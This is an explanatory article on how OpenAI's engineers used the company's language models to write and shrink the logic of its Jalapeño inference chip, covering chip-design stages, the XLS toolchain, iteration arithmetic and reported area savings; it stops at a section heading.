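# How OpenAI used its own AI models to design the Jalapeño inference chip, and why it keeps the chip for itself

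## The interviews, the chip and the steps of chip design

Jalapeño is the first chip that OpenAI has designed for itself. It is built for inference, which means running a trained language model to produce answers. Engineers call a chip designed for one kind of work an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), so Jalapeño is an inference ASIC. OpenAI unveiled it with the chipmaker Broadcom on 24 June 2026 and presented detailed results that August at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers. The chip drew attention partly for its speed and partly because OpenAI's engineers used the company's own AI models throughout the work.

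Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, described that way of working in an interview with the technology publication Tom's Hardware. Roach and Ahmed's *OpenAI Jalapeño design interview transcript* (2026) appeared on 28 September. Roach's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* (2026), a news article on who will get to use the chip, appeared 15 minutes later. Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, an article on the design work, followed on 30 September.

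Ho said that a talented team, with the help of AI, had set a "new baseline" for how long a chip takes to design, compared with the old one of roughly 18 months to two years. Ho also said that OpenAI had not replaced its engineers, who "just became super productive". Jalapeño is for OpenAI first, according to Ho, and the company expects to have its "hands full" with the chip for "a good long time", but it has not ruled out a broader rollout.

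Dates can support or undermine Ho's claim about design time to some extent. In his remark about engineers, he was partly describing the project and partly recommending its approach, since he went on to call it "a good model" for engineering in general. His statement about who will use the chip is a plan that OpenAI can change.

### Richard Ho

Ho trained in microelectronics at Manchester and earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, according to the optics society Optica's speaker biography, *Richard Ho*. Early in his career he co-founded 0-In Design Automation, which made tools for finding mistakes in chip designs before manufacture. USC Viterbi's *AI as ‘Green Field’ of Opportunity* (2025) calls him a pioneer in that field. He later worked on Anton, a line of supercomputers for simulating molecules.

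He then spent nearly nine years at Google, where he helped lead work on the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the closest precedent for Jalapeño. Google designs the TPU for its own AI models but also rents it to cloud customers. Lightmatter, a company that computes with light, hired Ho in 2022 and described him as one of the earliest engineers on the Cloud TPU. DCD's *OpenAI appoints former Google TPU leader as head of hardware* reported his move to OpenAI in November 2023. The board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, during Ho's first week, and Ho was among the employees who threatened to leave.

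OpenAI was not openly building a chip at that point. DCD found it advertising for "primarily a software team" to tune other companies' hardware to its needs. In a podcast interview with Lorica (2026), *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, Ho said that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had decided that infrastructure would set AI companies apart, and that they wanted to lower the cost of inference. He said they then talked to a number of start-ups before coming to him. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the start of design work to the middle of 2024.

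So Ho knows from experience what an ordinary chip schedule looks like and how mistakes slip through. He also worked on machine learning for chip design at Google, years before Jalapeño. But he is an interested party, because he is describing his own team's project, which relied on models that his employer sells, and he hinted to Tom's Hardware that OpenAI will soon have more to offer other chip designers.

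### What Jalapeño is

ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from the conference, lists 13.4 petaflops of computing power, 15.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a power rating of 700 watts. A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. The 13.4 figure applies to numbers stored in four bits each, a very coarse format that language models tolerate well. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can move data in and out of its main memory. The 700 watts is a ceiling, and OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that sustained power stayed at or below 550 watts on the workloads the company tested.

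ServeTheHome lists the chip's memory as 216 GiB, and Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) lists it as 232 GB. These are the same amount in different units. A gigabyte (GB) is 1,000,000,000 bytes and a gibibyte (GiB) is 2^30, or 1,073,741,824 bytes, so 216 GiB is 216 × 1.0737 = 231.9 GB, which rounds to 232.

Jalapeño is several pieces of silicon in one package. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeno inference processor* made out one large computing piece with six memory modules around it in the pictures that OpenAI and Broadcom released in June. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometre process. TechInsights also calls it "captive silicon", the industry's term for a chip that its owner keeps for its own use.

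Jalapeño has two steppings, or revisions of the same chip, called A0 and B0. Shan and colleagues give the 13.4 petaflops figure for B0, but the speed tests that OpenAI published in August ran on A0, which matters when comparing the test results with the specification.

### From architecture to working software

Chip design begins with architecture. Engineers decide which blocks the chip will contain, how much memory it will have and how data will travel between the parts. They produce a specification and usually a simulator that predicts how fast the design will run. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's simulator, chilisim, is accurate to within 5% of measured hardware. Ho's team avoided some risks at this stage by not using 3D stacking, in which layers of silicon sit on top of one another, or co-packaged optics, which brings optical links into the chip's package. It also chose an established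 AMD model for the ordinary server processors that sit beside Jalapeño, a choice Ho called "pragmatic" in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*. A wrong decision about architecture is easy to reverse on paper, but later it can be the most expensive kind of mistake, because all the remaining work depends on it.

Engineers next write code at the register-transfer level, or RTL, which describes what the chip's logic does on each tick of its clock. Registers are small circuits that hold bits. Between ticks, the logic computes new values from the old ones, and at the next tick the registers store the results. Engineers usually write RTL in Verilog, which looks like a programming language but describes circuits that all operate at the same time. Suppose an engineer writes a multiplier that rounds wrongly for one rare pair of inputs. If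 the engineer notices the mistake that afternoon, they can fix it by editing one line.

If not, the next chance is verification, which checks that the RTL does what the specification requires. Only the smallest circuits can be tested on every possible input. A unit with two 32-bit inputs has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests per second. Verification engineers therefore simulate the design on inputs that they choose or draw at random, and for some blocks they use formal tools, which prove that a property holds for every possible input. The resulting evidence consists of test results, proofs and a record of how much of the design the tests have exercised. To catch and fix the bad multiplier at this stage, someone has to notice a wrong answer, trace it to its source, correct the design and run the tests again.

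The steps so far make up the front end of chip design. The back end turns the code into a physical layout. Synthesis software translates the RTL into a network of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits. Placement software gives each cell a position on the silicon, and routing software draws the wires between them. Engineers judge the layout by power, performance and area (PPA), and improving one often worsens another. For example, a faster adder may take up more area because it needs more cells. Broadcom did much of the back-end work on Jalapeño. Fixing a logic error found during layout takes more than editing a line of code, because the corrected circuit has to fit among cells that have already been placed. Moving those cells can lengthen wires and slow down circuits that were working correctly, and the engineers then have to repeat their checks.

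Sign-off is the last set of checks on a chip's layout before manufacture. Static timing analysis adds up the delays along the paths between registers to confirm that signals arrive in time for the next clock tick. Signal-integrity analysis looks for wires that interfere with their neighbours. OpenAI ran these checks with standard electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the kind of software that Synopsys and Cadence sell. "There's no real alternative today," Ho told Tom's Hardware. Neither analysis checks the circuit's logic, so a multiplier that delivers the wrong answer on time can pass both.

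The next step is tape-out, when the team sends the finished design to the factory. The factory turns it into masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer of the circuit, and after that changing the design is expensive. OpenAI taped out in November 2025, according to Shan and colleagues, and the first chips came back about six months later, in May 2026, according to Infobae. Any fault that appeared only in the finished chips would have gone unnoticed for those six months, and fixing it in silicon would have required new masks and a second manufacturing run.

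Those early chips are called first silicon, and getting them to run is called bring-up. Engineers power them on, compare their behaviour with the simulations and gradually load real work. This produces measurements and a list of things to change. By 24 June, samples were running AI models in the lab at the frequency and power intended for production, according to OpenAI (2026). By late August, the B0 stepping, a revision of A0, was already in the factory. It improves performance per watt by up to 25%. Tom's Hardware considered that a large gain for a revision and a possible sign of design oversights in A0, but could not tell whether people or AI were responsible. Shan and colleagues describe the same changes as optimizations. Neither account identifies a particular error. The move to B0 shows that the team found a good deal worth changing after tape-out, but not how much of it involved fixing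 mistakes.

A working chip still needs software. Most important are the kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation of a model, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Engineers compare a kernel's speed with its roofline, the highest speed that the hardware allows:

highest speed = the smaller of (peak computing power) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

On Jalapeño's published figures, the compute and memory-bandwidth limits meet at about 870 operations per byte, which is 13.4 petaflops divided by 15.4 terabytes per second. A kernel that performs only 100 operations on each byte it fetches can therefore reach at most 1.54 petaflops, because it spends the rest of its time waiting for memory. Kernel bugs appear late in the process, but engineers can still fix them because software can be changed after the chips are made. Engineers can sometimes also write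 software that avoids a hardware fault, though it usually runs more slowly. In August 2026 OpenAI was still maturing this software and qualifying the chip for production, and the first deployment was due by the end of the year.

Real projects go through these steps repeatedly. OpenAI's engineers said at Hot Chips, according to ServeTheHome, that they started without a complete specification. They repeatedly simulated a workload, changed the RTL, measured the resulting circuit, verified it and tried it in layout, and the specification settled as they worked. An AI tool that shortens one pass through these steps also saves time on every later pass, and a team can use that time either to finish earlier or to improve the design further.

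### Automation before language models

Chip designers relied on automation long before language models existed. EDA software handles synthesis, placement and routing, and no team could position the cells of a modern processor by hand. Machine learning came later, but Cadence and Synopsys had already been selling AI-assisted design tools for several years before Jalapeño, as Tom's Hardware points out. In 2021 Google published a method in *Nature* for arranging the blocks of a chip with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. Google later named the method AlphaChip. It improved the layouts of three generations of TPU, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”* (2026). Ho's LinkedIn profile links to the *Nature* paper under his own work on machine learning for chip design. The method was used in the back end of chip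 design, to work out where on the silicon to put logic that engineers had already written.

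## Writing the chip's logic with AI models

OpenAI used its language models to help write the chip's logic, an earlier step than the one where Google had used AlphaChip. Xataka (2026), a Spanish technology site, reports that AI sped up this front-end work and contributed much less to the back end.

OpenAI did much of the work in XLS, an open-source toolchain that began at Google. Engineers describe a circuit in a language that resembles ordinary software, and XLS translates the description into Verilog. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), OpenAI wrote more than half of Jalapeño's core this way. The chip has 64 core slices, each with its own share of the memory. The figure excludes the networks that connect the slices and the chip's external interfaces. It also doesn't show how much of the code AI models wrote, since people can write for XLS just as easily. Ho said that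 most of the chip's RTL was new, in a mixture of XLS and Verilog, although the chip reuses some existing interface designs.

### From DSLX to Verilog

XLS's main language is DSLX, which looks much like the programming language Rust. XLS also accepts a restricted form of C++. The example below describes a circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Inference chips perform this operation constantly, but the example does not come from Jalapeño.

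```
fn multiply_add(a: u8, b: u8, total: u32) -> u32 {
    let product = (a as u32) * (b as u32);
    total + product
}

#[test]
fn multiply_add_test() {
    assert_eq(multiply_add(u8:20, u8:20, u32:10), u32:410);
}
```

The first function is the circuit. Its inputs `a` and `b` are 8-bit whole numbers, and `total` has 32 bits. The second line converts `a` and `b` to 32 bits before multiplying them, because in DSLX a product has the same width as the numbers being multiplied. An 8-bit product cannot exceed 255, so without the conversion 20 × 20 would come out as 144, which is 400 minus 256. The second function tests the circuit with the inputs 20, 20 and 10 and checks that the result is 410. An engineer can run this test before any Verilog exists.

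Nothing in the DSLX code mentions a clock, but a real circuit needs one. XLS first turns the code into a graph of operations and simplifies it. The largest possible product here is 255 × 255 = 65,025, which fits in 16 bits, so XLS can leave out the circuitry for the upper 16. It then estimates how long each operation takes and divides the work into stages that each fit within one tick of the clock. Tom's Hardware gives the speed of the Jalapeño chips in OpenAI's labs as 1.70 GHz, so a tick on that chip lasts about 0.59 nanoseconds. If the multiplication and the addition cannot both finish in that time, XLS places registers between them. Simplified by hand, the central part of the resulting Verilog would look like this:

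```
always @(posedge clk) begin
    product_reg <= a * b;
    total_reg   <= total;
    result      <= total_reg + product_reg;
end
```

All three lines take effect together at each tick. On the first tick, the circuit stores the product, 400, and the total, 10. On the second, it adds them and outputs 410 while the multiplier processes the next pair of inputs.

The DSLX version has no counterpart to the register `total_reg`, which holds the total for one tick until its product is ready. If an engineer writing Verilog by hand left it out and added `total` directly, the circuit would add 400 to the next total to arrive. If that total were 50, the answer would be 450 instead of 410. XLS inserts such registers automatically and redoes them if an engineer asks for three stages instead of two. In handwritten Verilog, that change can mean revising many lines and checking that every value still arrives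 on the right tick.

For larger blocks, which need more than single functions, DSLX also lets engineers describe processes that run continuously, keep values from one step to the next and exchange data through channels. DSLX is convenient, but it gives engineers less control over the resulting circuit. An engineer who wants a particular arrangement of gates and registers may have trouble getting the compiler to produce it, which is one reason to keep writing some blocks directly in Verilog.

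### Why models did better with XLS

Chris Leary, who presented Jalapeño at Hot Chips with Ho and their colleague Ravi Narayanaswami, explained the choice of XLS. Xataka quotes him as saying that AI was much better at things that looked like software, and that XLS benefited because it looks somewhat like software.

One likely reason is that language models learn to program from existing code, and there is far more public software than public Verilog because companies rarely publish their chip designs. DSLX is also obscure, but a model that has learned Rust already knows most of DSLX's syntax and conventions.

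The tools also give a model quicker and clearer feedback. If someone wrote `total + a * b` in the example above, the DSLX compiler would reject the line because it adds an 8-bit number to a 32-bit one. Verilog allows numbers of different widths in the same expression and pads or cuts them according to its own rules. Checking tools can warn about this, but the code may still compile and produce a wrong answer thousands of ticks into a simulation. A model can usually fix a line that the compiler has flagged, but both models and people find it harder to trace a wrong answer back through a simulation.

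Leary was talking about the models OpenAI had at the time. His argument would weaken as models became better at Verilog, which they did later in the project. XLS would still save work on timing and testing, whether people or models wrote the code.

### The design loop

Plausible code from a model is of limited use to a chip team unless someone can check it quickly. According to Infobae, engineers on the project could ask models to analyse, change or generate parts of the design and then test the results. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a model can also edit files, run the tools and read their output.

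Work on a single block would go roughly as follows. An engineer specifies what the block must compute, how fast it must run and how much area it may take up. The model writes or edits the DSLX. The tests run, and if one fails, the model receives the expected and actual results. When the tests pass, XLS produces Verilog, and synthesis software estimates the circuit's area and its slowest path. The model uses those figures to try another version. The engineer decides which versions to keep.

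Software that passes its tests is often good enough, but a circuit that does so may still be too slow for the clock or too large for its place on the chip. A model can also satisfy weak tests with a design that fails on untested inputs, so the loop is only as reliable as its checks. Ho told reporters that OpenAI was not claiming that anyone could build a leading AI chip with Codex alone, according to Xataka.

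At Hot Chips, OpenAI presented a loop for the whole chip that worked the same way on a larger scale. ServeTheHome summarizes it as "measure, verify, learn, change, and repeat". The loop included simulated workloads, so a block that met its own targets could still need changing, for example if it spent most of its time in the simulation waiting for data. OpenAI says AI helped by exploring different implementations and shortening the design, measurement and verification loops.

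OpenAI also said that major changes went into the design up to the day of the RTL freeze. After a freeze, a team changes the logic only to correct errors, so that verification and layout can finish on a stable design. Teams usually become reluctant to make large changes well before then, because a late change can break working logic with less time left to find the error, and can undo layout work in progress.

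Accepting major changes so late suggests that the team trusted its tests and could run them quickly. It could also mean that the specification settled later than the team wanted. ServeTheHome's account does not identify the changes, so it is hard to say how far each explanation applies. Accepting late changes gave the engineers longer to learn from their simulations before committing to a design. They still had less than nine months, because RTL work began in February 2025 and the freeze came before the November tape-out.

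### Iterations per day

Ho's interest in fast loops is older than Jalapeño. His view was that the time a chip takes to design depends on how many iterations the team can complete in a day. The relationship is simple:

working days = iterations needed ÷ iterations completed per day

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe Jalapeño. Suppose a block needs 120 iterations before it is good enough. In each iteration, engineers spend five hours writing and debugging the change, and the tools take another three to run tests and measurements. At one iteration per eight-hour working day, the block takes 120 working days, or about 24 weeks.

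If a model cuts the five hours to one, an iteration takes four hours, the team completes two a day, and the block takes 60 working days. The writing is five times faster, but the project is only twice as fast because the tools take as long as before. Even if the writing took no time, 120 iterations of three hours each would take 45 working days.

This is why fast checks matter as much as fast writing. A DSLX test that runs in seconds can reject a bad idea before the slower tools run. Agents can also work around the clock. At four hours per iteration, an agent could complete six a day and finish the 120 iterations in 20 days if it didn't need an engineer's decision between them. In practice it often would, and progress would then depend on how soon engineers could attend to it.

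The same arithmetic helps to explain the late changes. In the last five working days before a freeze, a team has five chances to get a change right if it completes one iteration a day, and ten if it completes two. But the formula treats the number of iterations as fixed, and a model that produces many poor versions can raise that number even as it shortens each iteration.

### Which models the team used

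The models improved a great deal while the engineers were using them, and accounts differ about which model they used first. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, a post from 18 November 2026, OpenAI says its engineers used o3-mini from early 2025. Two reports on that post, Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* and one from the Chinese technology site IT之家, name GPT-4o instead. Infobae had already named o3 in September. o3-mini and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, while GPT-4o answers without that step. All three were general-purpose models that OpenAI offered to the public in the first half of 2025, so on any of these accounts the team began without a model made for chip design. According to IT之家, OpenAI says even its early model could suggest substantial improvements to the power, performance and area of a circuit.

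The team later moved to more capable internal models. Infobae reports that towards the end of the project, the team was using precursors of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. These could work directly in Verilog and were close to operating some design tools on their own. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI also used GPT-5.6 Sol to design the chip. Ho told Tom's Hardware that the team had used "mostly Codex, Sol, the one before Sol" and was now moving on to Astra.

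The later models are hard to match to particular stages of the work. Ho's list covers both the design of the chip and the writing of kernels in 2026. He dated the start of "that work" to November 2025, but by other accounts the team had been writing RTL since February and taped out that November. Infobae's "end of the project" could mean the last months before tape-out, when OpenAI might already have had early relatives of Astra in house, or 2026, when the team was revising the chip into its B0 stepping. According to Infobae, OpenAI has not disclosed which internal models did which tasks. The Astra precursors may therefore have written anywhere from very little to a good deal of the first chip's Verilog.

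Better evidence of what the newest models can do with Verilog comes from after the project. For its November post, OpenAI tested five models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Each model received the existing hardware code and had to make the processor faster. The score depended on instructions executed per second, which is instructions per clock cycle multiplied by the highest clock frequency. OpenAI did not tell the models which programs it would use to measure speed. A design scored zero if it failed the correctness checks or took up more than 16 times the original area.

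When each run could use about 112,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra had with a similar number of tokens, IT之家 reports. In a second test, OpenAI gave the models a written specification and a code template instead of a working processor. All five models did better on this test than when improving the existing design.

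Part of that advantage may come from leaving out features. OpenAI acknowledged that a model starting from scratch could omit things like performance counters and extra instructions, which take up space but do little for the score. The tests also allowed a block to grow to 10 times its original size, which no commercial chip team would accept in return for speed alone. Jalapeño's engineers were using AI to make circuits smaller. The tests show that recent models can write small processors that work and run fast, but they are weaker evidence about production chips, where a design has to keep all its features and fit the space available.

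### Whether OpenAI used specialized models

Reports also differ on whether OpenAI used models made specially for chip design. A developer can make such a model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples from one field. For chips, the examples might be hardware code, measurements of the resulting circuits and records of engineers using design software.

Infobae reports that the internal models used on the Jalapeño project included some that specialized in chip design and were not available to the public. It does not explain how OpenAI specialized them or which parts of the chip they were used for. Speaking to Tom's Hardware, Ho named only Codex and OpenAI's general models and did not mention fine-tuning. Both accounts can be true, because Ho said "mostly", so other models may have been used too, and he was also talking about the kernel work.

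In November OpenAI described separate work in which its models improved circuits for the chipmaker AMD. According to Hardwareluxx, the models rewrote code in SystemVerilog, an extended version of Verilog, and Synopsys tools then checked the function, area and timing of the results. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that OpenAI did not say whether it had used unmodified versions of GPT. That uncertainty concerns the AMD work and does not settle what the Jalapeño team used in 2025.

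Ho told Tom's Hardware that every chip design team should be able to treat Jalapeño's schedule as a new baseline, but that depends partly on which models did the work. If general models did nearly all of it, a team with access to Codex could try to repeat it. If specialized internal models did the difficult parts, outsiders would have to wait for OpenAI to release something similar. Infobae reports that Ho wants to use the lessons of Jalapeño to improve OpenAI's commercial models. OpenAI is also now training a specialized model with Synopsys, called GPT-Synopsys, which is meant to operate Synopsys's design and verification tools as a professional chip designer would.

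## Making the arithmetic circuits smaller

Partway through the design, Jalapeño's engineers found that their early estimate of how much logic would fit on the chip was slightly wrong. A chip team has to make this estimate before the circuits exist. It decides how many arithmetic units it wants, guesses the area of each from experience, adds memory and wiring, and compares the total with the space available. The team learns the real area only after writing the circuits and putting them through synthesis.

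OpenAI could not simply make the chip bigger. Shan and colleagues describe its compute die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, as "reticle-sized", meaning about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. That limit is roughly 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres). The team asked AI models to fit the same arithmetic into less space, rather than leave out some arithmetic units and accept a slower chip. According to OpenAI's August results, this put more computing power on the chip without delaying it.

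Arithmetic circuits were a sensible target because the chip repeats them so often. At 1.70 GHz, 13.4 petaflops works out to nearly four million four-bit multiply-add operations per clock cycle, or about 60,000 in each of the chip's 64 core slices. Removing a few gates from the circuit's design therefore removes them from many thousands of copies.

### Why area depends on speed and power

Power, performance and area (PPA) trade off against one another partly because of how synthesis software picks standard cells. Most cells in its library come in several sizes, and the larger ones switch faster. The software can build a multiplier mostly from small cells if the clock is slow, but for a fast clock it has to use larger cells along the slowest paths, so the same Verilog takes up more silicon and usually uses more power.

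An engineer can therefore shrink almost any circuit by letting it run slower. A saving in area means little unless the new version runs at the same clock speed and uses no more power. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that the blocks its models worked on also improved in timing and power over the initial versions, which suggests the team did not simply trade speed for area.

OpenAI did not give the process, voltage and temperature conditions behind the figures. Transistors vary slightly from chip to chip, and a drop in supply voltage slows them down. Designers who assume pessimistic conditions need larger cells to meet the same clock speed, so a saving of 10% under one set of assumptions could be 8% or 12% under another.

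### How a multiplier works

Binary multiplication follows the same method as long multiplication on paper. Here is 13 × 11:

```
      1101      13
    × 1011      11
    ------
      1101
     1101
    0000
   1101
  --------
  10001111      143
```

Each row is either a shifted copy of 1101 or all zeros, depending on one bit of 1011. Each bit in a row takes one AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so four rows of four bits need 16 AND gates.

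The rest of the circuit adds up the rows, mainly with full adders. A full adder takes three bits from one column and produces two, one that stays in the column and one that carries into the next, so each adder reduces the number of bits by one. If the circuit also adds the product to an 8-bit running total, it starts with 24 bits, 16 from the rows and 8 from the total. It has to finish with 8, so it needs 16 full adders, ignoring overflow.

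Podcast Digest's *Chip design from the bottom up* summarizes a talk in which Reiner Pope of the chip start-up MatX uses this construction. Multiplying a *p*-bit number by a *q*-bit number and adding the product to a running total takes *p* × *q* AND gates and *p* × *q* full adders. Doubling the width of both numbers makes the circuit about four times as large.

Inference chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which, like scientific notation, have a sign, an exponent and a string of significant digits. To multiply two of these numbers, the circuit adds the exponents, which takes little circuitry, and multiplies only the significant digits. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has eight significant bits, so its multiplier needs 64 AND gates to produce the rows of bits that it then adds together. The usual four-bit format has two significant bits and needs only four of these gates. Jalapeño's specification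 shows a similar relationship between its four-bit and eight-bit formats. Tom's Hardware lists 13.4 petaflops for four-bit arithmetic and 3.4 for eight-bit, a ratio of about four.

Circuits for different formats also have to share the space on a chip. In *Inside an AI Chip*, a transcript of the same talk, Pope says that four-bit and eight-bit circuits of this simple kind are not really interchangeable, and that how much of each to include is one of the main choices in designing a chip. A smaller circuit for one format can therefore leave room for another.

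### Getting the same answer from less silicon

A designer can compute the same product in many ways. For example, the rows can go into the adders in any order. If the rows are added one at a time, the last addition happens late, and synthesis has to use large, fast cells to finish before the next tick. A tree of adders does several additions at once, so it finishes sooner and may be able to use smaller cells. But a tree also needs more irregular wiring, which can offset part of the saving.

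A multiplier can also use fewer rows. Multiplying by 7, or 0111 in binary, normally produces three nonzero rows. But 7 is 8 − 1, so the circuit can shift the other number left three places and subtract the original, which takes two rows. Chip designers have used a general version of this trick, Booth recoding, for decades. It needs extra logic to decide when to subtract, and in a narrow multiplier that logic can take up more room than removing the rows saves.

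Sharing hardware can save more than either of these. The two lines below always produce the same result:

```
if s { a * b } else { a * c }
a * (if s { b } else { c })
```

In software, the first line performs one multiplication, because the program runs only the selected branch. A direct translation into hardware has two multipliers and a selector that discards one result, because both branches exist physically. The second line chooses between `b` and `c` first, so it needs only one multiplier. Synthesis software can often find a case this simple. It is less likely to detect that two units in different parts of a design never need their multipliers on the same tick, because that depends on how the rest of the chip uses them.

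Experienced designers know all these methods, but the best combination depends on the number format, the clock, the cell library and the neighbouring circuits. The only reliable way to compare combinations is to build and measure them. An engineer might have time to try a handful of versions of one adder, whereas a model can try hundreds.

### What the models changed

In its November post on the compute blocks, OpenAI describes changes to the chip's matrix unit and vector unit. The matrix unit multiplies tables of numbers, which is most of the arithmetic in a language model. The vector unit does much of the rest, applying one operation to a whole row of numbers at a time. Engineers also call it the SIMD unit, for "single instruction, multiple data".

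The models changed the vector unit's floating-point adders and multipliers, its circuits for converting between number formats, and its reduction logic, which combines a row of numbers into one, for instance by summing them. IT之家 reports that they also changed the special function units, which typically compute functions such as exponentials. According to Hardwareluxx, the changes saved space by using alternative implementations, dividing the work differently between clock cycles, and sharing hardware.

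The models worked on the matrix unit's floating-point operations and low-precision dot products, in which a circuit multiplies pairs of numbers and sums the results. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less standard-cell area after synthesis and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder also shrank by about 15% but still took two cycles.

The multiplier result is the more surprising one. A one-tick multiplier doesn't need the registers that separate the stages of a two-tick design, but it has to finish the whole calculation in half the time, which normally requires larger cells. The redesign must have saved more area elsewhere than any larger cells added.

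Other companies had used AI on circuits of this kind. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* lists arithmetic circuits, such as adders and counters, among five areas of chip design where Nvidia uses AI. Jalapeño is unusual because general-purpose language models found some of the improvements by rewriting code.

### The published savings

OpenAI and the people who covered its presentations have given several percentages for these savings. The percentages refer to different circuits and sometimes to different quantities.

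| Circuit | Improvement | What the figure measures | Baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix unit | 10% | Area | A human-optimized design | Infobae |
| Matrix unit | About 10% | Standard-cell area, estimated | The unit without the models' changes | IT之家 |
| Vector unit | 8% | Area | The initial blocks | Shan and colleagues |
| Vector unit | About 13% | Standard-cell area, estimated | The unit without the models' changes | IT之家 |
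| BF16 multiplier | 56% | Some measure of PPA | A human baseline | ServeTheHome |
| One multiplier in the matrix unit | About 15% | Standard-cell area after synthesis | The earlier version | Hardwareluxx |
| One adder in the matrix unit | About 15% | Standard-cell area after synthesis | The earlier version | Hardwareluxx |

The 56% is the largest number and the least clear. ServeTheHome lists it among "measured PPA wins", next to the 10% saving in matrix-unit area, but doesn't specify what was reduced. It could be the multiplier's area, its power, or a score that combines power, performance and area. For example, if OpenAI multiplied area, power and delay together, cutting each by 24% would reduce the product by 56%, because 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 is about 0.44. Without a definition, the 56% should not be treated as an area saving.

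Even if the multiplier did shrink by 56%, the whole unit could have shrunk much less. If the multiplier fills a tenth of the unit, for example, shrinking it makes the unit at most 5.6% smaller, and the other circuits may have had less room for improvement.

OpenAI put the saving for the vector unit at 8% in August and about 13% in November, while its figure for the matrix unit stayed at 10%. One possible reason is that the November figures count only standard cells, which leaves out blocks of memory and the gaps between cells. If standard cells made up about 62% of the vector unit, a 13% saving in cells would be an 8% saving in the whole unit. The matrix unit might show no such difference because it consists almost entirely of arithmetic circuits. OpenAI may also have included more changes in its November count, such as some from the B0 revision. It has not explained the difference, so "8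 to 13%" is the safest summary for the vector unit.

It is also unclear how optimized the baselines were. "A human-optimized design" suggests that engineers had already worked hard on the circuits, whereas "initial blocks" could mean a first version that they expected to improve. A 10% gain over an already optimized design would be much more impressive. The percentages measure how much the models improved on the engineers' designs, and the engineers might have made some of those improvements themselves with more time.

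OpenAI describes the results as "silicon proven". The smaller circuits are in chips that run language models, which is good evidence that they work. The percentage savings haven't been measured in silicon, because that would require a second chip with the original circuits, which OpenAI had no reason to make. They are estimates from design software, which are the normal way to compare circuits but depend on the assumptions behind them.

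### From a smaller unit to a smaller chip

As Hardwareluxx points out, the savings apply to individual logic blocks and not to the chip as a whole. A simple calculation shows how much difference that makes. If a unit becomes 10% smaller, each one takes up 0.9 of its old area, and the number that fit in the same space is:

1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11, or about 11% more units

The effect on the whole chip depends on how much of it those units fill. OpenAI has not published that share, so suppose it is 30%:

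saving for the chip = share of the chip × saving per unit = 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, or 3%

On an 858-square-millimetre die, 3% is about 26 square millimetres. If the vector units filled another 10% of the chip and shrank by 13%, the saving would grow by 1.3 percentage points.

A 3% saving could be enough to make up for a small error in estimating the chip's size. Suppose the planned design had come out 3% too large. Without smaller circuits, the team could have recovered the space by removing a tenth of the matrix units, which take up 30% of the chip. That would have reduced the chip's peak computing power by a tenth, or 1.34 petaflops on the published specification. Shrinking every matrix unit by 10% frees the same space without reducing peak speed.

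Using the space for 11% more units would have been less straightforward. Matrix units usually come in regular grids, so a designer cannot always add a few more. Extra units also would not speed up a kernel limited by how fast data arrives from memory, as many are when a model produces one word at a time.

### Could people have found the same changes?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described this work on *The OpenAI Podcast* in October 2025, about a month before tape-out. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes his description of the method: "You take components that humans have already optimized and just pour compute into it". He said the model then came up with its own optimizations, and that the result was "massive area reductions".

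OpenAI later put the savings at 8 to 13% of a unit. "Massive" is a strong word for that, but a chip designer would be pleased to get 10% out of a circuit that colleagues had already optimized. Brockman did not think the models had found anything that human designers could not have. The experts had similar ideas on their lists, but some were 20 items down and would have taken another month to reach.

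Ho said in 2026 that the engineers did not always understand why a change worked. That is hard to reconcile with Brockman's version, because an engineer who has an idea on a list presumably knows why it might help.

Brockman and Ho may have had different changes in mind. Brockman was speaking before the design was finished, and the models improved a great deal afterwards. He may also have been describing the typical case and Ho the exceptions. The methods in OpenAI's November post support Brockman's account, since designers have long shared hardware between operations and moved work between clock ticks. But an engineer who recognizes the method may still find the resulting circuit unfamiliar. For example, they may see that a model has rearranged an adder tree without knowing why that arrangement is smaller than 50 similar ones.

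Synthesis software makes this more likely because it relies on rules of thumb, since finding the smallest possible circuit is impractical for all but tiny designs. It can therefore produce different circuits from two pieces of code that behave identically. A model that tries enough versions will sometimes find one that happens to suit the software, and there may be no deeper reason for the improvement. The gain is real if it remains in the finished layout, but it could disappear with a new version of the tool or a different clock speed.

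### Accepting a change without understanding it

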